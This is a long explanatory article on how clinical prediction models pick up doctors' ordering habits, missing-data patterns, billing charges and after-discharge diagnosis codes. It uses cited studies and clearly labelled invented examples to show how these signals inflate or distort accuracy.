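The hour of a blood test predicts survival because it is a proxy for other things, so moving a test from 4 am to 4 pm would not save anyone. The most obvious of these is whether the patient is in hospital, since early-morning tests come from inpatients much more often than afternoon tests do. The researchers found that clinical setting explained "some, but not all" of the relation between hour and survival. They give no percentage in the main text, so the remaining effect could be large or small.

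If a ward draws blood from every patient before the morning round, a 4 am test shows that the patient had been admitted, but not that a doctor was worried that night. Daily variation in some laboratory values may also contribute to the link between the hour of a test and survival. The study can't fully separate these explanations.

Other evidence supports the general idea that sicker patients undergo more tests. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared the amount of data in 10,000 surgical patients' records with an anaesthesia provider's rating of their health. The rating draws on direct assessment of the patient and on sources outside the record, so a sparse record does not automatically lead to a healthy rating. In the year before the operation, patients whose disease constantly threatened their lives had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as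 healthy patients, after adjustment for age, diagnosis, procedure and other factors. A developer who keeps only patients with plenty of laboratory data will therefore train the model on sicker people.

The Boston comparison covers only very simple models, each using one type of test and almost nothing else. Agniel and colleagues chose them to compare timing and results on equal terms, and say that a proper survival model would include diseases, drugs, smoking and family history. With those inputs, the hour of a white cell count might add very little, or it might still add something if it reflects a doctor's impression that nobody wrote down. The study was not designed to find out which. When the researchers repeated it with readmission within 30 days as the outcome, timing again did better, for 56 of 70 tests, but those models were just as simple.

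### How a model takes in the pattern of measurement

Full clinical models can use the pattern of measurement in several ways. The simplest is a missing-value indicator, an extra column that is 1 if someone measured the quantity and 0 otherwise. In a logistic regression, lactate could then enter the sum z as

b₁ × m × x + b₂ × m,

where x is the lactate value and m is the indicator. If nobody ordered the test, both terms are zero. Suppose fitting gives b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = 0.4. A reassuring lactate of 1.0 then adds 0.9 to the log odds, which makes the patient's odds about 2.5 times those of an otherwise identical patient without the test. The model rates a normal result as worse than no result, much as in the 4 am example.

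An indicator doesn't show how old a value is, so for data collected over time, a developer can add the interval since the last measurement. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, built both the indicator, which they call a mask, and the interval into GRU-D, a version of the gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it, called the hidden state.

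When a value is missing, GRU-D starts from the last measured value and moves it gradually towards the average. The rate of this decay depends on the interval δ:

γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b))

x̂ = m × x + (1 − m) × (γ × x_last + (1 − γ) × x_mean).

Here x̂ is the value the network receives, x_last is the most recent measurement and x_mean is the average of all measured values in the training data. The network learns w and b separately for each variable. The max keeps γ between 0 and 1. The network receives the most recent measurement unchanged when γ is 1, and a value close to the average when γ is near 0.

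In this invented example, the average lactate is 1.8, w is 0.2 per hour and b is 0.

| Hours since first test | Lactate measured | m | δ (hours) | Old value carried forward | GRU-D input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 1 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 2 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 12 | none | 0 | 12 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 13 | 2.0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At hour 12 the network receives 1.9 although nobody has taken blood for half a day. It can tell this apart from a real 1.9 because it also receives m. For example, the update gate, which controls how much of the old summary the network replaces, is

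z = σ(Wx̂ + Uh + Vm + b),

where h is the previous hidden state, σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and W, U, V and b are learned weights specific to the gate. Through Vm, the absence of a test can change the summary directly. GRU-D also multiplies the hidden state by a second decay factor at each step, and this factor can depend on the intervals of all the variables at once.

Che and colleagues trained GRU-D to predict deaths among intensive-care patients and plotted the input decay it had learned. For most of the 33 variables, the decay rate was almost constant over 24 hours, but a few, including temperature, arterial pH and respiration rate, had a large decay. The large decay probably reflects patients' physiology at least as much as staff behaviour, because yesterday's temperature is a poor guide to the current one. The interval since the last test can therefore indicate both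 how stale a value is and how closely staff are watching the patient, and GRU-D doesn't separate the two. Removing the interval to exclude the effect of clinicians' behaviour would also remove the information about staleness.

### Why filling in missing values may leave the pattern in place

Many developers fill in missing values before training, a step called imputation, but this often leaves the pattern of measurement in the data. If every missing lactate becomes exactly 1.8, a decision tree can single out a narrow range around 1.8 in which most patients had no test. If the developer carries old values forward, a run of identical numbers indicates that nobody repeated the test. As Che and colleagues point out, a single filled-in number looks the same as a measured one. But a flexible model uses many numbers together, and the filled-in ones can form a recognizable pattern.

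More elaborate imputation hides more of the information about which tests doctors ordered. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to fill in missing values for 39 routine laboratory measurements. Staff had measured only 43.1% of the entries in the table. The prediction model then received a number for every measurement on every day, with an indicator that always read "present", so it received no direct information about which tests a doctor had ordered. However, each row still stood for a day on which someone had drawn blood, so the model still had the number and spacing of those days.

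Imputation can also do harm. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial early-warning score for ward patients in a South Korean hospital. Some of the researchers work for the score's vendor. The score estimates the chance of death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within six hours. Such an event occurred in 217 of the 6,039 hospital stays. More than 80% of the stays without an event had no lactate result, compared with about 7% of the stays with one.

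By default, the score uses the patient's last known result, or a normal value if there is none. Filling in a normal value in effect treats a doctor's decision not to test as evidence that the patient is fine. With this default, the AUROC was 0.918. It fell to 0.883 when the researchers replaced missing results with random values near the average of the measured ones, and to 0.827 when they used multiple imputation by chained equations, which predicts each missing value from the patient's other data. With the random values, the average score of patients without an event rose from 7.7 to 10.6 out of 100, while that of patients with an event hardly changed. The measured results come from people whom doctors had reason to test, so values near their average make an untested patient look sicker than she probably is.

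The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers did not retrain the score. It had learned from data in which missing results looked normal, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar inputs. Sim and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by training two new models, one on age and five vital signs and the other on the same inputs plus a yes-or-no indicator for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests. Adding the indicator raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849, although neither model used any laboratory results.

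### How much accuracy comes from the pattern alone

In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death within the next 12 hours, using 23,426 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. A model given only the number of times staff had recorded each vital sign and laboratory test and the number of hours without a recorded vital sign had an AUROC of 0.76. A model given the measured values and the patients' baseline characteristics reached 0.85. A model given both sets of information reached 0.86, but the difference from 0.85 was not statistically significant.

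On this evidence, the pattern contains a lot of information, but nearly all of it is also in the values. A patient with falling blood pressure gets more blood pressure readings, and a model given the pressure itself gains little from the number of readings. However, Shi and colleagues filled gaps in the values with the median, and a model can sometimes recognize that repeated value, so the values-only model may have had some access to the pattern too. The pattern's true contribution could be somewhat larger than the difference between 0.85 and 0.86.

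The study also found that staff measured some groups of patients less often. After adjustment for severity and other characteristics, Black patients had an average of 9.65 temperature readings in the first 24 hours, compared with 11.70 for White patients. A model that has learned to treat frequent measurement as a sign of danger could underestimate the risk of patients whom staff watch less closely for reasons other than lower risk. The researchers did not test whether their models did this.

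The cancer study by Lübberstedt and colleagues has the most detailed controls. They followed 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital. From 10 to 30 days of laboratory data, they predicted which of 162 diagnoses would newly appear in a patient's record within two years. The full model had a mean AUROC of 0.734, and a model that received only the number of measurements and the length of time they covered had 0.649. The second model's margin over chance (0.5) was a little under two thirds of the full model's. But according to the methods section, models restricted to one type of summary also received age and sex. If this applies to the counts model, as seems likely, part of its 0.649 comes from age and sex rather than measurement.

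In another control, the researchers shuffled the laboratory tests among the model's inputs, so that the creatinine value, for example, might arrive in the input meant for sodium. The number and spacing of the tests stayed the same, but the AUROC fell to 0.57. They conclude that the model depends on which test produced which value and not on monitoring patterns alone. The shuffle supports that conclusion convincingly, but it cannot show how much the model also uses the patterns, because misplaced values distort the predictions of a model trained with each value in its proper place. The AUROC was even lower than the 0.649 that test counts can achieve without any values.

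The researchers also tried to remove tests that doctors had ordered while already investigating the diagnosis. The 39 measurements are routine and usually come as part of a panel, so a sodium value seldom means that a doctor was worried about sodium. When they excluded diagnoses recorded within 90 days of the laboratory window, the AUROC for death barely changed (0.696 against 0.697), but for bacterial infection it dropped by 0.062. But some of that drop occurred because the exclusion also removed patients who had further infections later.

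A smaller study shows why such comparisons need a baseline. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) compared ways of handling missing inputs in 678 trauma patients, 21.7% of whom had severe injuries. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted chance and outcome, where lower is better. Fitting a separate model for each combination of available measurements scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with missing-value indicators 0.299. Predicting 21.7% for every patient would score about 0.170, so the separate models barely improved on this baseline and the other two methods did worse. The separate models' advantage also came mostly from patients with no missing data. The study is therefore stronger evidence that missing-value indicators can harm a model than that the pattern of missing data improves prediction.

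### When ordering habits change

The case for using test timing is that it captures clinical judgement. A doctor who orders a test at 4 am has examined the patient and heard the complaint, and the order may be the only record of her judgement. Agniel and colleagues suggest uses that don't require an early warning. Insurers could include test timing in life expectancy estimates, and researchers with billing claims but no laboratory results could guess which results were abnormal by looking for tests that doctors soon repeated. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* argues that early-warning systems also benefit, and that respecting doctors' natural ordering patterns may improve accuracy more than collecting complete data.

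The argument is weaker for early warning, because the AUROCs in these studies do not show how many of the patients a model identified had been overlooked by doctors.

The pattern of testing is also useful only as long as the habits behind it last. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which used data from a Belgian hospital to predict bloodstream infections from central lines, warns that missing-value indicators assume that data go missing for the same reasons in training and in use. In that study, the three imputation methods performed about equally well with or without indicators. Shi and colleagues' comparison suggests that indicators also add little in intensive care, where staff measure the important quantities often. The Korean result suggests that leaving them out may reduce performance more on ordinary wards, where most patients have few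 tests.

A model that relies on test orders can fail when ordering practice changes. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 ward patients deteriorate, and doctors order a lactate test for 40 of these 50 and for 160 of the other 950. The risk is 20% for patients with an order and 1.25% for those without, and a model that uses only this indicator has an AUROC of 0.82. If the hospital then adds lactate to the standard blood test for every admission, the model gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 20%. It therefore predicts that 200 will deteriorate, four times the actual number, and its AUROC falls to 0.5 because everyone has the same score. Recalibrating the model would correct the average risk but leave the AUROC at 0.5.

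The model's own advice can change which tests doctors order. Suppose the hospital asks doctors to order a lactate for anyone whose score passes 10%. The order then raises the score further before the result arrives, and a doctor could take the rise as confirmation that the patient is getting worse. Conversely, if a low score reassures a doctor and she orders no tests, their absence keeps the score low. If the developer later retrains the model on these records, the orders will partly reflect the earlier model's scores, but the new model will be trained as if they were independent clinical judgement.

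## Hospital charges, stroke codes and models that predict the next record entry

Agniel and colleagues compared the order with the result for one laboratory test at a time. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, gave a model a record of nearly everything that staff had done for a patient on the first day in hospital, but no test results or vital signs. The model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that had the full record. Billing codes for stroke, and newer models that generate a patient's next record entry, add a further difficulty because the outcome being predicted is also a record of people's decisions.

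### Predicting from the hospital bill

The charges came from the Premier Healthcare Database, a collection of administrative records, and covered 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Each charge records a test, drug, procedure or other service that the hospital billed, with a date but no reliable time.

The paper lists the first-day charges of one patient with a heart attack. They include an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests, aspirin, heparin and a bed with heart monitoring, along with blood cultures, an antibiotic and a drug that opens the airways. The list contains no results, but a reader can guess that the doctors suspected a heart attack and were also thinking about the patient's lungs. A reader can even guess some of the results, because doctors decide what to do next partly based on what the first tests showed.

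Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call a process-of-care signal "clinician-initiated" if it comes from a clinician's specific decision rather than from routine. Charges don't show which tests were routine, so they could only infer this from how common a charge was.

For each outcome, they trained three models. The first used demographics, the second added admission details, and the third also added charges up to the end of the first calendar day. The third model was a gated recurrent unit network that read up to 100 charges. They compared its results with those in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (2018), by Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues, whose models also used notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

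| Outcome | Share of eligible stays | AUROC from charges | AUROC from the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.7% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of about a week or longer | 20.7% | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the charges model as only modestly worse than the full-record model. This understates the gap for deaths, where the charges model ranks 11 of every 100 pairs wrongly, compared with 5 for the full-record model.

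The charges model, however, had several disadvantages. It had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, whereas the full-record models had 24 hours. Rajkomar and colleagues also tuned their models to each of two hospitals, using over 200,000 GPU hours. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used one simple model per outcome for all 973 hospitals and trained each in less than a day. Because the two studies had different patients and prediction times, the gap between their AUROCs doesn't measure how much test results and vital signs improve prediction.

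Clinicians' actions also don't account for all of the 0.89 AUROC. The models without charges already captured most of the signal. Some admission details reflect decisions, such as the specialty of the admitting doctor, but a patient's age does not, and age alone is quite informative about the risk of death. The argument depends on how much adding charges improved the AUROC, which is less than the headline comparison suggests.

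The researchers also trained a model only on patients with heart attacks, and it predicted the outcomes of heart-attack stays in 2018 better than the general model did. They suggest that the same action means different things in different patients, which is plausible because a second troponin test is routine after chest pain but unusual after a hip operation. But heart attacks made up only about 1% of the stays, so they had little influence on the general model's training, and a model trained on blood results might have shown the same difference. The researchers selected these patients by a billing category that hospitals assign after discharge, and they acknowledge that a hospital would need another way to identify them on the first day.

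### What a baseline of clinicians' actions can test

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should first beat a model that uses only clinicians' actions. They also propose that its developers show that the improvement comes from information clinicians did not create or could not easily interpret, such as raw images or continuous monitoring.

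The second condition matters because a full record contains clinicians' opinions as well as measurements. The 2018 models could use notes, and a doctor's comment that a patient is unlikely to survive the night could improve a prediction more than any blood test. The 0.06 lead in predicting deaths could therefore come partly from judgements that staff recorded in the notes but not in the billing data.

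The comparison also doesn't show that the full-record models rely on orders. Suppose doctors give intravenous fluid to all patients whose blood pressure falls below a certain level and no others. A model that has only the fluid charges and a model that has only a yes-or-no column for low pressure will produce the same scores and the same AUROC. The first model's success doesn't show which column a model with both would use. If a shortage then forces doctors to ration fluid, the model based on charges will get worse, but the one based on pressure may not.

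Shi and colleagues found this kind of overlap in intensive care, where measurement counts predicted death fairly well but improved predictions very little when added to the measured values. To find out what a full-record model relies on, a researcher would have to change or remove the orders among its inputs, keep the results fixed, and see how its scores change. Training a separate model on measurements alone would show how much accuracy is possible without the orders. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues could not run either test because their data contained no measurements.

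A fair version of their test would use the same patients, prediction time and type of model for both sets of inputs. The prediction time is especially important because few actions have been recorded at triage. A model using vital signs with an AUROC of 0.80 at triage could be more useful than a model using charges with an AUROC of 0.89 at midnight, even though comparing AUROCs alone would favour the charges model.

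The main practical risk described in the paper is that a doctor will order a test, get a normal result, and then investigate further because the order itself raised the model's score.

They also see a use for such a model beside one that reads measurements directly. If a doctor's actions after a CT scan of the lungs imply a low risk but a model trained on the images predicts a high one, either the image model has misread the scan or the doctor has missed a clot. Either way, a second look is worthwhile. They suggest that models based on charges could help hospitals plan beds and staff.

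### Who receives a stroke code

The models trained on charges predicted outcomes that were fairly easy to record, namely whether a patient died in the hospital and how long the stay lasted. A stroke that happens after the patient goes home enters the record only if several people act on it.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, used a logistic regression on demographics and earlier diagnoses to predict stroke after an emergency visit. The model's largest weights, in log odds, are below, with standard errors in brackets. They also used the same inputs to predict death within 30 days.

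| Earlier entry in the record | Weight for stroke | Weight for death |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.302 (0.012) | 0.041 (0.014) |
| Accidental injury | 0.285 (0.095) | 0.007 (0.101) |
| Colon cancer screening | 0.242 (0.178) | −0.475 (0.222) |
| Abnormal breast finding | 0.224 (0.092) | 0.162 (0.110) |
| Acute sinusitis | 0.220 (0.155) | 0.056 (0.166) |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.218 (0.029) | −0.017 (0.034) |

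Earlier strokes and cardiovascular disease are known risk factors for stroke, but it is much less obvious why a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy or a blocked nose should predict one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that these entries identify people who use a lot of medical care. A woman with a breast lump on her record has had an examination or a scan, and someone with a sinusitis code has seen a doctor about it.

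The label depends on the same behaviour. Leaving aside mistaken codes, the chance that a patient with features X receives a stroke code is

P(code | X) = P(stroke | X) × P(seeks care | stroke, X) × P(tested | seeks care, stroke, X) × P(coded | tested, stroke, X).

A developer who names the column "stroke" treats the last three factors as the same for everyone. In the invented example below, heavy and light users of care have the same risk of stroke, and every stroke that doctors test for gets a code.

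| Group | Strokes | Sought care | Tested and coded | No code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 heavy users | 200 | 180 | 162 | 38 |
| 10,000 light users | 200 | 120 | 96 | 104 |

A logistic regression would give heavy use a weight of 0.53 for stroke, although heavy use has no effect on the disease. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, adding patients or testing on held-out data would not expose the error. If the hospital used the scores to decide whom to call back for a brain scan, it would call back light users less often than heavy users, even though light users have 104 of the 142 uncoded strokes. It would then find more of the heavy users' strokes, and a model retrained on those codes would give heavy users even higher scores.

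"Moral hazard" in the paper's title is economists' term for using more of a service because an insurer pays for it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that an algorithm can reproduce and even magnify existing errors because health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly.

The table alone is weaker evidence than its strange predictors make it seem. The weights for colon cancer screening and sinusitis are less than one and a half times their standard errors, so either could be zero. Ranking diagnoses by weight size tends to put those with uncertain weights at the top. The weights for injury and abnormal breast findings are better supported, but injury could be linked to stroke in other ways. For example, an elderly person may fall because of a small, unrecognized stroke.

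Weights for death within 30 days can't be used to identify false risk factors for stroke, even though death usually reaches the record whether or not the person sought care. Injury has almost no weight for death, and screening has a negative one, perhaps because doctors mostly screen people who are fairly well. But cardiovascular disease also has no weight for death, and the weight of an earlier stroke drops from 0.302 to 0.041, although both are real risk factors for stroke. To show that heavy use of care inflates the weights, researchers would need a measure of stroke that doesn't depend on how much care people use, such as a brain scan of everyone in a sample.

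### How a next-event model learns

A stroke model has one label, but researchers have since trained models in which almost every entry in a patient's history is first a label to predict and then an input for predicting later entries. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) described one such model, Delphi-2M, in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained it on the records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. Delphi-2M is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and has 2.2 million parameters.

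Each participant's record becomes a list of top-level ICD-10 codes and the age at which each first appeared, along with sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. The researchers also insert "no event" entries, on average one every five years, so the model can update its predictions during long gaps.

At each point Delphi-2M gives every possible next event i a rate λᵢ. The sum of the rates is Λ. The chance that event j comes first is λⱼ / Λ, and the waiting time T until the next event follows an exponential distribution with rate Λ. Training minimizes the loss for the event plus the loss for the waiting time:

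loss = −log(λⱼ / Λ) − log Λ + ΛT = −log λⱼ + ΛT.

The first term after the second equals sign is small when the model gave a high rate to the code that appeared. The second term penalizes high rates during periods when no code appears.

Suppose an invented participant can have only three events, with yearly rates of 0.06 for high blood pressure, 0.03 for diabetes and 0.01 for septicaemia, a severe blood infection. The rates sum to Λ = 0.10, so the expected wait for the next event is ten years. If a septicaemia code appears after two years, the loss is 4.8. It would have been 2.9 if the septicaemia rate had been eight times as high. Training therefore raises the predicted septicaemia rate for people with similar records. The loss would change in the same way whether these people were more likely to get septicaemia or only more likely to have it recorded.

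### Where the diagnosis was recorded

UK Biobank combines diagnoses from participants' own reports, general practices, hospitals and registries, but not every source is available for every participant and period. Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M's predictions reflected these gaps. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicted rates ten times as high, on average, in people who already had another hospital diagnosis as in people who did not. Hospitals supply 93% of the septicaemia diagnoses, and the model predicted a septicaemia rate eight times as high in people with any other hospital data as in people without.

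Some of this difference must be real, because people who have been in hospital are usually sicker. But someone whose hospital records are missing from the database is very unlikely to receive a septicaemia code, even if they develop septicaemia. An unrelated hospital diagnosis gives the model evidence that the records are there. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some of these associations may reflect true diagnostic pathways and conclude that others appear to be artefacts. They do not estimate how much each contributes.

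Participants had to be alive to enrol, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before enrolment. Staff recorded smoking, drinking and body mass index at enrolment, so a model could have learned that deaths occur only after these entries appear. To break this link, the researchers moved the entries by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They concede that this probably also weakened the true effects of smoking and weight.

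Delphi-2M predicted the next diagnosis with an average AUROC of about 0.76 within groups of the same sex and similar age. The researchers note that such predictions often follow from an acute illness or from doctors refining a diagnosis over a few weeks or months. The average was still 0.70 when predictions were made ten years before the diagnosis, so the model does more than complete diagnoses already in progress. But it predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a single blood measurement that reflects average blood sugar over recent months.

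When the model was tested on 1.93 million people in Danish registries, its average AUROC was 0.67, against 0.69 in a similar test in UK Biobank. The Danish diagnoses came from one national hospital register, so the model could not have relied there on UK Biobank's mixture of sources. This is good evidence that much of what it learned carries over to another country. But the test doesn't separate predicting disease from predicting care, because a Danish patient also has to reach a hospital and receive a diagnosis to count as a case.

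### Simulated patients in Epic's Cosmos

The largest published model of this type comes from Epic Systems, which sells health-record software. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a family of transformers called Comet, which Epic now calls Curiosity, on 115 billion events from 118 million patients in Cosmos, Epic's pooled database. The events include diagnoses, medication orders, billed procedures, laboratory results and the start and end of each visit, but not vital signs or notes.

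Comet learns to predict the next entry in a patient's record, including entries that mark the passage of time, and then simulates many possible futures for the patient. The predicted risk of a disease is the share of simulations that contain its code, excluding those that end too early without it. If 4 of 40 simulations are excluded and 9 of the other 36 contain a liver cancer code, the predicted risk is 25%.

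Here too, the codes that define a disease depend on visits. In one set of tests, a chronic disease counted if its code appeared at two outpatient visits or at one emergency visit, urgent-care visit or admission. A person who sees a doctor monthly has more chances to get a second outpatient code than someone who goes yearly. The developers also kept only patients with at least two face-to-face encounters within two years. This avoids treating people who get their care elsewhere as healthy, but it excludes many of the people whose illnesses are least likely to be coded.

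Waxler and colleagues also tested whether Comet could predict liver, pancreatic, biliary and rheumatic diseases before their first diagnosis code. For most of the 18 diseases, the largest model assigned a risk of at least 10% to more than a quarter of the eventual patients weeks before that code. Waxler and colleagues say this analysis can't distinguish early detection from a diagnostic investigation already under way. For acute pancreatitis, which starts suddenly, the AUROC was barely above chance until the day of diagnosis. Predictions were better for slower diseases, but these also allow more time for both signs of the disease and doctors' actions to enter the record.

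The final prediction for each patient used the opening entry of the visit at which the diagnosis first appeared, with the department's specialty and any recorded complaint. A patient may be seeing a rheumatologist because another doctor already suspected the diagnosis. The developers avoided starting simulations later in the visit because that risked leakage. Cosmos records only the day of a diagnosis, and Comet's training sequences generally place diagnoses at the start of the visit, before tests that may have led to them.

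For some tasks, the user wants to predict the recorded event itself. A hospital planning its beds needs to know who will come back, whether because of illness, anxiety or poor care at home. Comet reached an AUROC of 0.770 for readmission within 30 days, against 0.717 for the best task-specific model. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026) lists hospital operations among the future uses, along with chronic disease management and differential diagnosis. For the last two, the difference between having a disease and having its code in the record matters much more.

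### Checking predictions against outcomes outside routine care

Waxler and colleagues tested their model on a random 10% of patients, who attended the same health systems over the same years as the training patients. The test therefore could not reveal recording habits common to both groups. They call for prospective validation and suggest separating training and test data by time. These steps would help show whether the predictions stay accurate over time, but they would not fix the label if researchers still took the outcome from diagnosis codes.

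The same limitation applies to *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model*, a May 2026 preprint. It tests Curiosity on adults sent home from emergency departments with abdominal pain in 2022, using 30 days of follow-up within Cosmos. A patient who gets worse at home and never returns to a participating hospital could look like one who recovered.

Death registers avoid much of this problem, and Delphi-2M predicted death as the next event with an AUROC of 0.97. But many of those predictions follow a serious diagnosis. In one participant, a pancreatic cancer code raised the predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold. Predicting death well after such a code does not show that the model can identify people with undiagnosed disease.

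To tell whether a model detects disease or predicts who gets diagnosed, researchers need to examine people regardless of whether a doctor suspects anything. UK Biobank offers a possible test because it measured participants' HbA1c at enrolment. Shmatko and colleagues used those measurements as a rival predictor of later diabetes codes, but the measurements could instead serve as the outcome. If a high Delphi-2M score identified participants who had no diabetes code but whose HbA1c was already in the diabetic range, that would be evidence that the model detects disease. If, among participants with equally high HbA1c, the score mainly identified those who went on to receive a code, that would suggest that the model also predicts who gets diagnosed. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than average, so the results might not hold for people who avoid both doctors and research studies.

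## Diagnosis codes assigned after the patient has left

Many models use diagnosis codes as inputs to predict something that happens during a hospital stay, such as the patient's death, even though the hospital only finalizes the codes after the stay ends. This problem differs from the one in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's data, where a stroke code was a doubtful label because it depended on who sought care.

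### How a hospital arrives at the final list

Ramadan and colleagues describe an imaginary patient who enters hospital with unspecified abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, and the patient goes into septic shock, then several days later has a cardiac arrest and dies. Early in the stay, the only diagnosis anyone could have entered was abdominal pain. After the death, a coder reads the signed notes and lists the diagnoses for the bill, including the appendicitis, the shock and the arrest. The hospital may edit this list if the insurer disputes it.

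MIMIC keeps only the final list of diagnosis codes. According to the database's documentation page *diagnoses_icd*, the diagnosis table has no column for the time each code was entered. A developer who adds this table to the inputs therefore gives the model the whole list, whatever the prediction time.

American hospitals also flag whether each condition was present on admission, but the flag is not enough to make a code usable. Ramadan and colleagues point out that, under federal guidance, coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes. It records a judgement in hindsight about when the disease began and does not show when anyone recognized it. The invented woman with sepsis would get a "yes" because she had sepsis when she arrived, even though no doctor had seen her by 09:15.

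### Predicting death from the codes alone

Ramadan and colleagues trained models to predict death during the same admission from ICD codes alone, to measure how much a finished list of codes reveals. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, with 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. No patient in the training set appeared in the other two sets.

Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.976 (95% confidence interval 0.973 to 0.980). XGBoost and random forest, which both combine many decision trees, reached 0.973 and 0.971. Ramadan and colleagues write that these results are better than those of published models trained on the same data with many more kinds of input. However, one of the two works they cite, the study by Rajkomar and colleagues, used records from other hospitals, so the comparison is less direct than it sounds. Still, a list of codes without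 any blood pressure readings did better than the 0.95 that Rajkomar's models achieved with the full record of the first day, probably because the codes describe the whole stay, including how it ended.

The table shows some of the 20 codes with the highest odds ratios in the logistic regression. An odds ratio is the number by which a code multiplies the odds of death when the other codes stay the same.

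| Code | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subdural haemorrhage with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
| Encounter for palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 |
| Transient visual loss | 96 | 46 to 203 |
| Acute maxillary sinusitis | 37 | 12 to 112 |

For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 2%, a cardiac arrest code raises the predicted risk to about 82%. Brain death has a lower odds ratio than cardiac arrest, which makes no medical sense because a brain-dead patient is legally dead. But the odds ratio for brain death is very uncertain. Patients with this code also tend to have other codes, such as bleeding in the brain, and the regression divides the effect among them.

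Rare codes add to the uncertainty. Ramadan and colleagues dropped any code with a variance below 0.0001. A yes-or-no input has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the share of admissions in which it occurs, so a code could stay in the model if it appeared in about one admission in 10,000, or some 42 in the dataset. With so few patients, one or two more survivors can change the odds ratio greatly. The order of the codes near the top of the list therefore means little, though the intervals for cardiac arrest and palliative care are narrow enough to leave no doubt about those two.

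Chance is unlikely to explain the result for transient visual loss, whose interval starts at 46. The paper reports only that such codes were more common among patients who died. Some of the odd entries may have arisen when the researchers converted ICD-10 codes to ICD-9. One of the 20 codes specifies the right foot, a distinction that ICD-9 does not make. Another is avian influenza, which is very unlikely to have affected dozens of patients at one Boston hospital.

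### Codes for decisions, and a scratched cornea

Several of the codes ranked most important by Ramadan and colleagues record decisions by staff, patients and families. Encounter for palliative care ranked first in the random forest and fourth in XGBoost, and do-not-resuscitate status ranked second in the random forest and first in XGBoost. The rankings also include codes for physical restraints and for a procedure not carried out because the patient decided against it.

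A do-not-resuscitate decision can come days before a death or within the last hour, and the final code is the same in both cases. If the hospital's own system records the time of the order, a developer could use the order only for predictions made after it. Even then, an alarm based on the order would be of no use to the doctor who had just discussed resuscitation with the family.

The code for a superficial injury of the cornea, the clear front of the eye, was the 17th most important in XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code may be a sign of low risk. It would then be an unusual process-of-care signal, because the recording of a minor injury would suggest that the patient had no serious one.

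The ranking can't confirm this, because XGBoost's importance score measures how much a code improves the model's fit, not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. The code could instead identify some of the sickest people in the hospital, since deeply sedated patients can injure their corneas when their eyes don't close fully. Counting the deaths among admissions with the code would show which explanation is right.

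The paper also gives two death rates, 2.0% of admissions in the results and 4.7% of patients in the abstract. The rate per patient is higher because patients had 2.3 admissions each on average, and at most one of those could end in death. The number of deaths should be the same for both rates, but the results give 8,417 and the abstract 8,573. The paper does not explain the difference, which is too small to change either percentage after rounding.

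### How much the published models would lose

Ramadan and colleagues also checked how often other researchers use these codes. In November 2024 they searched Google Scholar for prediction studies based on MIMIC, sorted them by citations per year, and went down the list until they had 50 for each of the two latest versions of the database. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used ICD codes from that admission as inputs, even though, according to the documentation of both versions, the codes are assigned after discharge.

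The figure applies to frequently cited studies of one public database. Ramadan and colleagues suspect the problem is at least as common in private hospital data, which outsiders can't inspect, but acknowledge they have no findings to support this.

They also did not measure how much each of the 37 models gained from the codes. In an invented example, a model without the codes has an AUROC of 0.75. The developer then adds a code that appears in the records of 60% of the patients who die and of nobody who survives. The model can now rank those 60% above every survivor. If it ranks the other 40% as well as before, the AUROC becomes

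0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90.

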